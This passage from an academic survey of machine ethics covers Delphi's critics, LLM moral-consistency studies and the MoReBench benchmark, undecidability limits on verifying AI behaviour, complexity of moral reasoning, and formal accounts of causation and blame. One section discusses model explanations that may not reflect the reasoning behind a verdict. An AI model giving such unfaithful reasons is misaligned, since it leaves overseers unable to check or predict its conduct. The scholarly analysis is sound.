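The best-known criticism of Delphi is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). It objects to the whole task of predicting moral judgements from text, and calls such systems "unsafe at any accuracy".

One of their arguments starts from what training does. Suppose 100 people judge the same situation, and 70 call it wrong while 30 call it okay. Models like Delphi usually learn by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy, which for this situation is

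−70 log *p* − 30 log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to "wrong". The minimum is at *p* = 0.7. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the result of polling the annotators, and Talat and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect more from it. If the model then prints only its most probable answer, users see "it's wrong", just as they would if all 100 people had agreed.

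Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality as a question that polling can answer. Polling does work well for some questions. When people at a contest guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was very close to the true weight. But prejudices that most people share do not cancel out. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is a majority opinion in parts of Europe. Ethical views also change through dissent, and a model trained on opinion in a slave-owning society would have treated abolitionist views as noise.

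This is a convincing argument against treating a majority's verdict as correct, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the majority is right. They say Delphi describes certain people's judgements, which they don't necessarily endorse, and that it isn't fit to guide everyday decisions. Talat and colleagues answer that a program that prints "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its designers intended. They also point out that varied opinions, though welcome in a survey, make a moral code contradict itself.

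Delphi could instead have printed "70% of our annotators called this wrong". That output would still be useful for predicting what people of a certain background will say. But it would clearly be a report of opinions rather than a verdict, and users would have to answer the moral question themselves.

Learning from examples also leaves the earlier difficulty of choosing the description, because somebody has to decide which facts to mention before a written situation reaches Delphi. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality and on paper. They also note that some of the Norm Bank's judgements are not about morality. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is advice about health.

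### What tests of language models have found

General-purpose language models learn from arguments as well as verdicts, and their training text includes the abolitionists' case against slavery. Unlike Delphi, they can therefore set out the considerations on each side and explain how they bear on the decision. Researchers have tested whether the models' verdicts are consistent and how good their reasoning is.

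The results on consistency are poor. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 in the preprint) with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models chose more altruistically than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with the better outcome, they showed a stronger omission bias than people, favouring doing nothing over acting.

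A second study, with 490 people, found the same bias and another that the human participants did not have. Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions to swap "yes" and "no" without changing the physical act. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to both wordings. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

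This goes wrong if a doctor asks one day whether she should continue a treatment and the next day whether she should stop it, and gets "no" both times. If "no" means that she ought not to, the two answers contradict each other by axiom D of standard deontic logic. If it means only that she doesn't have to, the answers are consistent but don't help her decide what to do.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to an even smaller change, relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about how far models agree with people cannot be upheld, because the layout of the questions influenced the answers. The same caution applies to any study that uses only one form of each question.

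Most tests still check whether a model's verdicts match people's, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts*. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues instead compared models with professional philosophers. People have to make that comparison, so it is hard to repeat on a large scale. *MoReBench* (2025) assesses models against a checklist that philosophers wrote.

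The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios. In some the model advises a person, for instance on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others the model must decide what to do itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules so that sick children get scarce medicine. Fifty-three people with a doctorate or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, 23,018 in all. A criterion might require the answer to mention a certain person's interests, or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. Each has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for faults.

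Another language model marked the answers. In its worst category, its agreement score with human experts was 76 out of 100. The researchers applied the checklist to the models' "thinking traces", the working that a model writes before its final answer. They tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of criteria satisfied.

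| What the criteria assess | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 69.1 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 71.0 (Qwen3-30B) |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9 | 26.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.1 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Helping with the decision | 50.1 | 27.0 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 71.1 (GPT-5-mini) |
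| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 (GPT-oss-120b) | 85.5 (GPT-5-mini) |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing one consideration against another. Deontic logic also leaves that weighing to the user. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that relying on a tutor could weaken players' thinking and lead them to lose games in the next tournament. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes wrote that it should give a balanced analysis, then offered no concrete steps.

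A score near 50% is better than it looks, because experts who tried to write good 500-word answers averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The scores also depend on length, since a longer trace has more chances to satisfy a criterion. This may be why smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company. When *MoReBench* corrected for length, that order changed in most of the model families. Skill in mathematics or programming did not predict the scores. All these models are at least a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to how their successors would do.

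A separate set of 150 scenarios tested whether models could reason within a particular moral theory. The models averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics, 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism and 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. *MoReBench* suggests that models may score higher on Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them more, or because of how developers train models on people's preferences.

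A model that appears to reason well on a benchmark might only be imitating good reasoning from elsewhere. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They list two further difficulties: moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, and a model used worldwide serves people with different moral views. They recommend tests that try to expose imitation as well as tests that look for evidence of competence. For example, a tester might change one fact in a familiar dilemma so that the usual answer is wrong, and a model that had merely absorbed that answer would repeat it.

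The distinction matters in practice. An account of the paper from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives the example of letting a model allocate organs for transplant. No test can cover every patient who will need a kidney, so a hospital would want evidence that the model responds to the right features of a case. Researchers do not yet agree on how to get that evidence. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that existing benchmarks define moral competence differently and therefore reach different conclusions.

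### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model's explanation of its verdict may not accurately describe how it reached that verdict, because the model produces the explanation as it produces any other text, by predicting what should come next. People therefore can't rely on the explanation to check the model's reasoning or to predict what it would do in similar cases.

The experiments on wording give some reason to doubt that the reasons a model gives are what produced its verdict. If a verdict changes when "Case 1" becomes "(A)", the label helped produce it. The model's justification would be unlikely to mention the label. It would refer to rights or welfare instead, and might give a good reason that had no effect on the verdict.

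*MoReBench* compared the quality of each model's thinking trace with that of its final response. After a correction for length, models with better traces tended to give better responses, but the correlation was moderate (0.47) and could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.08). Without the correction it was only 0.21. Even a strong correlation would not show that a response rests on the reasons in its trace, because the two can be equally good and give different reasons. For models such as GPT-5, outsiders usually see only a summary of the trace. *MoReBench* cites Anthropic's "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" on the general question of whether traces reflect a model's actual reasoning.

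Mikhail's trolley experiments showed that people cannot always explain their verdicts either, so it would be unfair to demand perfect explanations from a machine.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A nurse who asks a model about Mrs Adams's tablets can judge the reasons it gives on their merits, as she would an argument in a book, wherever they came from. But a hospital that wants to let the model decide without supervision needs to know whether those reasons produced the verdict. If they did not, good reasons in one case are no assurance that the model will decide well for the next patient.

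### Working from both ends

In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) propose using principles and examples to correct each other. They adapt the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises one or the other until they fit together. In the computational version, the principles are formulas or code, and the judgements are statistics from representative samples of experts and the public.

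Their example is a program that matches donated kidneys to patients. An obvious principle is to maximise the number of transplants, but several allocations may reach the same maximum while giving kidneys to different people. Suppose the designers break ties in favour of patients in better general health. When they run the program on real data, they may find that it disadvantages poor patients, whose poverty makes them more likely to have other illnesses. Most people would find this unfair, so the designers amend the principle and test it again.

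The procedure would also let a principle overrule public opinion. But Awad and colleagues have no formula for deciding which of the two to revise, and leave this to collective reflection. For example, a German commission on self-driving cars, which began work in 2016, ruled that a car must not choose between potential victims by age, but surveys found that the public would generally spare the young. One could revise the rule to fit the surveys or conclude that the public is wrong, and either choice could lead to a consistent position.

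Jiang and colleagues built a small system that decides automatically. It collects Delphi's verdicts on a situation, its parts and paraphrases, along with verdicts based on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It marks which verdicts conflict. An optimisation program then looks for a set that keeps as many verdicts as possible, weighted by importance, while avoiding conflicts, and the system adopts the majority verdict from that set. The system was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi alone on a set of difficult questions and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank.

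In this system, a verdict on the original situation or a paraphrase counts three times as much as one from a rule. The researchers chose those weights because the resulting verdicts agreed well with human annotators on development data. Gert's rules could therefore correct Delphi's mistakes about what people think, but were unlikely to correct mistakes in people's own moral judgments.

Developers of language models have brought principles back in another form. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a method called constitutional AI, in which the company writes a list of principles in ordinary English. During training, a model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and judges which of two answers follows them better. Those judgements then serve as training data.

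A constitution of this kind has an advantage over 1.7 million anonymous judgements because the public can read it and argue about it. This allows some of the debate that Talat and colleagues say is missing. But its principles do not work like the axioms of a logic, from which conclusions follow by rules that apply regardless of meaning. A principle such as "avoid serious harm" has an effect only through the model's interpretation of it, which the model learned from examples. Arvan's worry about letting a machine settle the meaning of moral words therefore applies here too.

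Suppose two companies give their models the same rule, "Keep a patient's confidences unless this would put her in serious danger." Both models receive Mrs Adams's message about her tablets, and one tells her doctor while the other does not. The companies can't tell from the rule alone which model misapplied it, because it doesn't define "serious danger". They could add a definition, but its words would need interpreting too. They could instead test the models on hundreds of patients' cases, but they would have to phrase each case in several ways before trusting the results.

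## Do theorems about computation limit moral reasoning by machines?

A hospital cannot test a model on every possible patient, so it might prefer a checker, a program that reads another program and reports whether that program could ever give a patient dangerous advice. Theorems from the 1930s and 1950s imply that no checker can be right about every program. Some writers have concluded that machines cannot answer some moral questions, or even that machines cannot reason morally.

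### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. Running a program is only a one-sided test of which kind it is. If it stops, the matter is settled, but if it is still running after a year, it may yet stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this:

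1. Suppose that a program H always answers correctly whether a given program stops on a given input.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it asks H whether P stops on its own text. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D loops for ever. If H answers that D will not stop, it stops.
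4. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result. If some programs compute a function with a certain property and others do not, no algorithm can tell for every program which kind it is. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the usual proof, which can be adapted to the hospital. Suppose an unrelated program M runs before a check-in program that everyone agrees is safe, so that patients get their answers only after M stops. If M stops, the combined program gives the same safe answers as the original, but if M runs for ever, no patient gets an answer, which is not safe. A checker that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones could therefore always tell whether M stops.

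### The suspect railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, restate the halting problem as a trolley case. An engineer with a bad record has written the software for a railway switch and may have hidden an instruction in it that sends a train onto a track where people are working, perhaps on a certain date or after a rare sequence of signals. She hands over the source code, and a robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto that track while people are working there. Otherwise, it must release her and let her install the software.

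The robot has all the information, and the code determines which act is right. The engineer also promises that her software runs in linear time, which means that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the length of the input. This rules out endless loops, but Englert and colleagues prove that the robot still cannot always tell which act is right. For any program B and any input for it, one can write switch software that responds to a sequence of *n* signals by running the first *n* steps of B on that input. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers, and otherwise along the safe track. This software always finishes quickly, but some sequence of signals endangers the workers if, and only if, B eventually stops. A robot that could judge all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem.

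The result rules out a single algorithm that is right about all of the infinitely many programs she might have written. It does not rule out a correct judgment of any particular program, since either "release her" or "detain her" is correct for that program, and a trivial algorithm that always prints the correct answer exists. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses the same point about Rice's theorem. Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, accepts that one can decide whether some AI systems comply with ethical norms on some inputs, "just not all the time". Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases might be rare, but add that "most" is difficult to define when there are infinitely many programs.

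They deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard could do better than the robot. To be right every time, the guard would need an ability that no computer has. Fox defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that if a physical process can compute a function, so can a Turing machine, the simple mathematical model of a computer that Turing used in his proof. If this is true and human thought is a physical process, a human guard has the same limit as the robot. Nobody can prove the thesis mathematically, but anyone who thinks people don't have this limit has to explain why.

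The robot's failure may also not be a moral one. Englert and colleagues define moral behaviour as doing what the facts about the code require. By that standard, a judge who frees a guilty defendant for lack of evidence behaves immorally, even if she reasoned well. A robot that cannot tell whether the software is safe can still reason about what to do when in doubt. For example, it might release the engineer and refuse to install her software, but the thought experiment does not allow this.

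### Programs that people can check

Designers do not have to accept arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and therefore always stops. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. This is impossible in practice even for short inputs, because 300 bits, which is fewer than forty characters of ordinary text, have more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

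Melo and colleagues suggest an easier method. A second program, the judge, inspects each output as the network produces it and replaces any that it rejects with a stock reply that it accepts. The combined system therefore never produces an output that the judge would reject. But whoever writes the judge still faces the problem of stating what is acceptable. If the judge is too strict, the system will give every patient a stock reply, such as advice to contact a doctor.

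A language model that works as an agent runs in a loop, with its output feeding into the next step, so it may never stop. A limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee that it will stop, but the kind of limit matters. Fox observes that Rice's theorem does not cover properties that include a time limit, because two programs can compute the same function while only one of them meets the limit. If being moral requires acting in time, the theorem does not prove that deciding which machines are moral is impossible, though it may still be impossible. The switch software also has a time limit, but the robot's problem is still undecidable because the limit grows with the input, which can be any length. A fixed limit avoids this, because a program that always stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, so there are only finitely many inputs to check.

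Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software, and a proof in a system such as Isabelle that the software meets the specification. A computer can check such a proof even when no algorithm could reliably find it. A robot that approved only software with a valid proof would reject some safe programs, but it would never approve one that violated the specification. As Motherboard noted in its report on the paper, the halting problem does not stop people from proving particular programs correct. This approach works well for a railway switch, where the specification might be "never send a train onto a closed track", but nobody has a comparable specification for "treat patients well".

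Englert and colleagues also worry that a government whose weapon committed a war crime might cite the halting problem and call the crime a provably unavoidable exception. That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem implies only that an algorithm meant to judge every case will fail in some case, not that this weapon had to fail in this one.

### Passamonti's drone

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, aims at machines that infer their moral principles from data, and argues that they cannot reproduce human moral reasoning. The example is a military drone whose target is protected by human shields. In outline, the argument is:

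1. The drone answers a moral question by running a program that searches for a solution.
2. Because of the halting problem, a machine cannot determine in advance whether its search will end.
3. So the drone may go on searching and never decide.
4. So it cannot reason morally as people do.

A "Moral Checking Machine" that found out beforehand whether the drone would reach an answer would also have to solve the halting problem.

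The second step overstates the theorem. No machine can predict for every program whether it will stop, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program will. A program that scores two options and picks the higher score always stops. Most machines that learn from data are neural networks, which stop after a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the drone runs a network in a loop, its designers can add a time limit and an instruction to hold fire when time runs out. A human pilot also cannot always tell whether another minute's thought would settle the question, and has to attack or turn back before the fuel runs out.

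If the argument worked, it would apply equally to machines whose programmers wrote the principles by hand, since the halting problem applies to programs however they were made. Yet Passamonti leaves open whether such machines could be moral.

Passamonti calls moral reasoning "computationally intractable" for these machines, but that is different from undecidable. An intractable problem can be solved by an algorithm that takes far too long on large inputs, while no algorithm solves every instance of an undecidable problem. The undecidability of the halting problem gives no estimate of how long a computation takes, so it cannot show that moral reasoning is intractable. Showing that moral reasoning is undecidable would require a proof that an algorithm for answering every moral question of some kind could be used to solve the halting problem. Such a proof exists for the railway switch, because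 the right act there depends on what a program will do, but nothing about human shields makes the drone's choice depend on whether a program halts.

### The cost of finding the best act

An algorithm is useless to a machine that must act before the algorithm finishes. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the computation needed to apply moral theories grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable if it grows exponentially, like 2^*n*.

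Suppose a nurse has thirty patients and can telephone any combination of them. There are 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 possible combinations, from nobody to everybody. Comparing them at one per second would take 34 years. A computer that compared a billion per second would need about one second, but each extra patient doubles the number of combinations. The same computer would need 37 years for sixty patients and 39 billion years for ninety.

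If the benefits of the calls simply add up, the nurse can avoid the long comparison by asking, for each of the thirty calls, whether it would do more good than harm. The comparison becomes necessary when one call changes the value of another. For instance, telephoning Mr Brown may make it pointless to telephone his wife. Stenseke's example is a salad bar with thirty ingredients, where pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes are each delicious but disgusting together.

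For consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes, Stenseke first assumes the agent has an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan's outcome. Finding the best plan still takes exponentially many steps, and even more if the order of the actions matters. For example, four possible actions give 15 plans, or 64 if order matters. Real agents have no oracle and must predict consequences from incomplete information while the situation changes, which Stenseke finds intractable as well.

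An agent with a duty never to lie can reject a lie without predicting its effects, which seems to save computation, but it still has to work out what its duties jointly imply. With thirty basic facts, each true or false, a full truth table has 1,073,741,824 rows, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in every case. Once classical logic includes relations such as "*x* is *y*'s doctor", no algorithm can tell for every argument whether it is valid. A program that searches for a proof will eventually find one if the argument is valid, but may run forever if it is invalid. Stenseke also finds difficulties in applying general rules, in the meaning of moral terms, and in cases where the right act depends on what other people will do.

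Stenseke treats virtue ethics as learning from experience, so the number of examples needed matters as well as the computing time. If thirty yes-or-no features describe a situation and the correct verdicts follow no pattern, a learner would have to see all of the roughly one billion possible situations. Delphi needed far fewer examples because actual moral opinions do follow patterns.

### Good enough

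Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion depends partly on the conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but no one has proved it. More importantly, the results concern exact solutions and the hardest inputs of each size. In practice, inputs may be small or have a structure that makes the problem easier, and a solution may be useful without being the best.

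If the nurse has time to call only ten of thirty patients, there are 30,045,015 ways to choose them. She could avoid comparing them all by picking the most useful call first, then repeatedly adding the call that would increase the total benefit most, which takes 255 evaluations. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that this shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible benefit if no call does any harm and no call becomes more useful because she has made others.

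Stenseke discusses approximations but mostly sets them aside, because someone would have to justify how far from the best is acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. Losing a third of the benefit may be tolerable if the calls are meant to reassure people, but not if they save lives. Nurses face this difficulty as well as machines, and a nurse who insisted on comparing thirty million lists would be neglecting her patients. A utilitarian can also keep "do whatever has the best outcome" as a standard and recommend simpler rules as guides, so the amount of calculation required does not refute the theory.

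### Bounded Morality

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, try to explain moral theories themselves as ways of coping with limited resources. They represent a situation as a network in which the nodes are people, groups or other things that matter morally, and the links show which of them affect one another. Moral breadth, *b*, is the number of nodes and links that the agent represents separately. Moral depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that it follows the consequences. In their simplest model, the cost of reasoning is

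α*b* + β*bH*^*p*

where α, β and *p* are constants. The first part is the cost of representing the situation and the second is the cost of looking ahead. If all three constants are 1 and the agent has a budget of 1,000, it can look 99 steps ahead with a breadth of 10, but only 9 steps with a breadth of 100 and a single step with a breadth of 500. An agent that considers more people cannot follow the consequences for them as far.

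Their worked example is a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two groups. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads slowly. The outcomes have negative values because polarisation is bad. If the moderator looks only two steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems better (−0.088 against −0.297). Over an unlimited period, sanctioning only the extremists is better (−0.634 against −0.955). Kanwal and colleagues call the difference of about 0.32 the regret of the short-sighted choice. Too little breadth can lead to equally bad choices. If the moderator represents the extremists and the connector as one group, it has to treat them all alike, however far ahead it looks.

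On this account, each moral theory saves effort in a different way:

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Add up everyone's welfare |
| Duty-based ethics | Moderate | Moderate | Rule out forbidden acts before comparing the rest |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Choose the act that is best for whoever does worst |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Act from learned dispositions |
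| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Concentrate on close relationships |

The framework helps to explain why people who share the same values may still disagree, since one may have considered more people and the other more distant effects. It is a less plausible explanation of why moral theories disagree. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 1 units of welfare, and another gives them 5 each. A utilitarian prefers the first because the total is 11 instead of 10. A contractualist of the kind in the table prefers the second because the worse-off person gets 5 instead of 1. Unlimited computing power would not resolve this disagreement, or lead a Kantian to accept making a false promise. The framework also defines regret as a loss of total welfare, so it measures every theory by a standard that utilitarians already accept. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about welfare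 itself, and describe their versions of the theories as caricatures.

They assume that the agent knows what welfare is and how the situation will develop, and that it always finds the best plan its representation allows. Their simple formula for the computation required also leaves out the worst-case work of comparing plans, which is why the nurse's thirty calls required so much computation. An agent with great breadth and depth could therefore need far more computation than the formula implies.

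Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole. Kanwal and colleagues cite earlier psychological studies as evidence that breadth and depth vary separately, including findings that time pressure impairs deeper moral reasoning. Their only demonstration, the social network example, is a calculation with numbers they chose. An experimenter could give participants a fixed time to think about a decision, increase the number of people it affects, and measure whether participants consider fewer of its later consequences. The experimenter could also give utilitarians and Kantians more time and see whether their verdicts move closer together, as they should if the two theories differ mainly in how they save effort.

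## Can accountability be defined formally?

The family of the man who ended up in intensive care after a reassuring check-in message will want to know whether the message was the cause, how far anyone was to blame, and who will explain it to them. Computer scientists have exact definitions of causation and blame. Critics argue that such definitions fail to capture accountability, which is a relation between the people who acted and the people they must answer to.

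### Two arsonists

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, which burns down. If it took both matches to burn the forest, the but-for test correctly identifies both men as causes. If either match would have been enough, the test identifies neither man as a cause, because the forest would have burned even if one of them had not dropped his match.

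Halpern and Pearl's alternative uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how some depend on others. Let *A* be 1 if the first arsonist drops his match and 0 if he does not, let *B* do the same for the second, and let *F* be 1 if the forest burns down. The equation for *F* depends on the version of the story:

- It takes both matches: *F* = *A* × *B*
- Either match is enough: *F* = max(*A*, *B*)

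The equations work in only one direction, since putting out the fire does not change whether the match was dropped. To find what would have happened without the first match, one sets *A* to 0, ignoring whatever made the man drop it, and recalculates *F*. The result is 0 if both matches are needed to start the fire and 1 if either is enough.

Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

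1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, the outcome occurs with the event and does not occur without it.
3. The event has no superfluous parts. (Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because the sneeze adds nothing.)

When either match is enough, we can test the first one by setting *B* to 0. The forest then burns if the first man drops his match and survives if he doesn't, so his match is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the other man's.

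Condition 2 needs restrictions. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we may suppose that Suzy did not throw, Billy's throw also counts as a cause, although his rock hit nothing. Halpern and Pearl dealt with this by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle and limiting which settings we may consider. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified the limit by letting us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we take it away, the bottle shatters whatever else we hold fixed.

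This change affects the arsonists too. Both men did drop their matches, so we can no longer set *B* to 0 to test *A*. When either match would have been enough, the cause is now the two matches together, and each is only part of it. Halpern thinks what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his new version. He also admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

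All these versions depend on the choice of variables. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains that lightning cannot be a cause of a forest fire in a model that has no variable for lightning. Suppose the hospital's investigators include the reassuring message and the patient's decision to stay at home, but not the managers' decision to replace nurses' telephone calls with automated check-ins. The managers' decision then cannot be a cause in their model. The family's lawyer could add the missing variable and repeat the calculation, and both sides would at least see exactly where they disagreed.

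Many programs for moral decisions have no definition of cause. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, criticise those that compare the world before and after an act and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots someone on the track just before a bystander diverts the trolley, such a program counts the bystander as responsible for that death. Their program uses a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, which defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. In one of their cases, two factories pollute a lake at the same moment, and either discharge alone would have left a village without drinking water, so both count as causes. One factory makes loudspeakers and the other makes life-saving medicine, which matters a great deal to who deserves blame but does not affect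 causation.

### Eleven voters and ten marksmen

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* assigns each act a degree of responsibility for an outcome. An act that did not cause the outcome has degree 0. Any other act has degree 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make that act decisive.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of her six voters could have reversed the result without any other vote changing, so *k* is 0 and each of the six bears a responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides, making the score 6–5, before a given voter becomes decisive. So *k* is 5 and each of the eleven bears 1/6. By the same formula, each arsonist bears 1 if both matches were needed to start the fire and 1/2 if either was enough.

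These numbers measure how near each act came to being decisive. They are not shares of a fixed total, since the winning voters' degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to less than 2 in the landslide. They are useful to engineers, because the failure of a component with degree 1 would bring down the system. But they are a poor measure of guilt. The arsonist in the second version gets 1/2 instead of 1 only because another man did the same, and few juries would reduce his sentence for that. Chockler and Halpern do not claim to measure guilt, and they deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to him, which they think moral judgement requires.

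They also define a degree of blame, which depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the average of her degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles has live bullets but not which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

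In another example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the danger is well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so it cannot settle the argument.

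### Blameworthiness and its price

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives. Suppose an agent does *a* when she could have done *b*, and let φ be a bad outcome. Their definition starts from how much likelier *a* made that outcome, judged by the probabilities before she acted:

δ = max(0, probability of φ if she does *a* − probability of φ if she does *b*)

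It then makes an allowance for what the better act would have cost her. The blameworthiness of *a* relative to *b* is

δ × (*N* − max(0, *c*(*b*) − *c*(*a*))) / *N*

where *c* is the expected cost of an act and *N* is a number greater than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less cost counts as an excuse. If she had several alternatives, her blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives.

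In one of their cases, a man does not pull a lever, and six people die. If he had pulled it, five of them would still have died, but the sixth would have had only a 0.2 probability of dying.

- For each of the five deaths, the probability is 1 whatever he does. So δ is 0 and he is not blameworthy.
- For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If pulling the lever would have cost him no more than doing nothing, his blameworthiness is 0.8.
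- Suppose instead that pulling it would have broken his arm, that we put this cost at 5, and that *N* is 10. The allowance is (10 − 5)/10, which halves his blameworthiness to 0.4.

The definition correctly distinguishes the death he might have prevented from the five he could not have prevented. But the answer of 0.4 is only as reliable as our judgment of how bad a broken arm is, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the allowance for cost is somewhat subjective.

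Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her act made no difference to it. In the ordinary trolley case, someone who diverts the trolley has a blameworthiness of 1 for the death of the man on the side track, costs aside, because he would otherwise have lived. But she would have diverted it even if he were going to survive, so she did not intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that many people would call her responsible for the death without blaming her for it. They think a judgement of moral responsibility needs causation, blameworthiness and intention, but they do not say how to combine the three.

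The choice of variables also matters here. In the version where the side track loops back and the man's body stops the trolley, a model may have separate variables for the trolley hitting him and for his death. The agent then intends the trolley to hit him but doesn't intend his death. If a single variable covers both events, she intends his death, even though her plan and motives are the same in both models.

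Groups raise a further problem. Suppose a fishing fleet takes so many fish that the stock collapses. If each fisherman had good reason to expect the others to overfish, his own restraint would almost certainly have made no difference, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. Yet the blameworthiness of the fleet, treated as a single agent, is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting, and leave how to divide a group's blame among its members to further research. The same thing could happen in a hospital where the programmer, the manager and the clinician each assumed that objections to the fever threshold would be ignored.

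### A protocol that identifies the culprit

Cryptographers have formalised accountability under that name. In 2010 Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt proposed a definition for protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages in tasks such as electronic voting, auctions and contract signing. It includes a judge, which can be a program. The judge examines the evidence and may issue a verdict such as "*a* broke the protocol" or "*a* or *b* broke the protocol". Leaving aside errors with a negligible probability, a protocol provides accountability for a goal if it meets two conditions:

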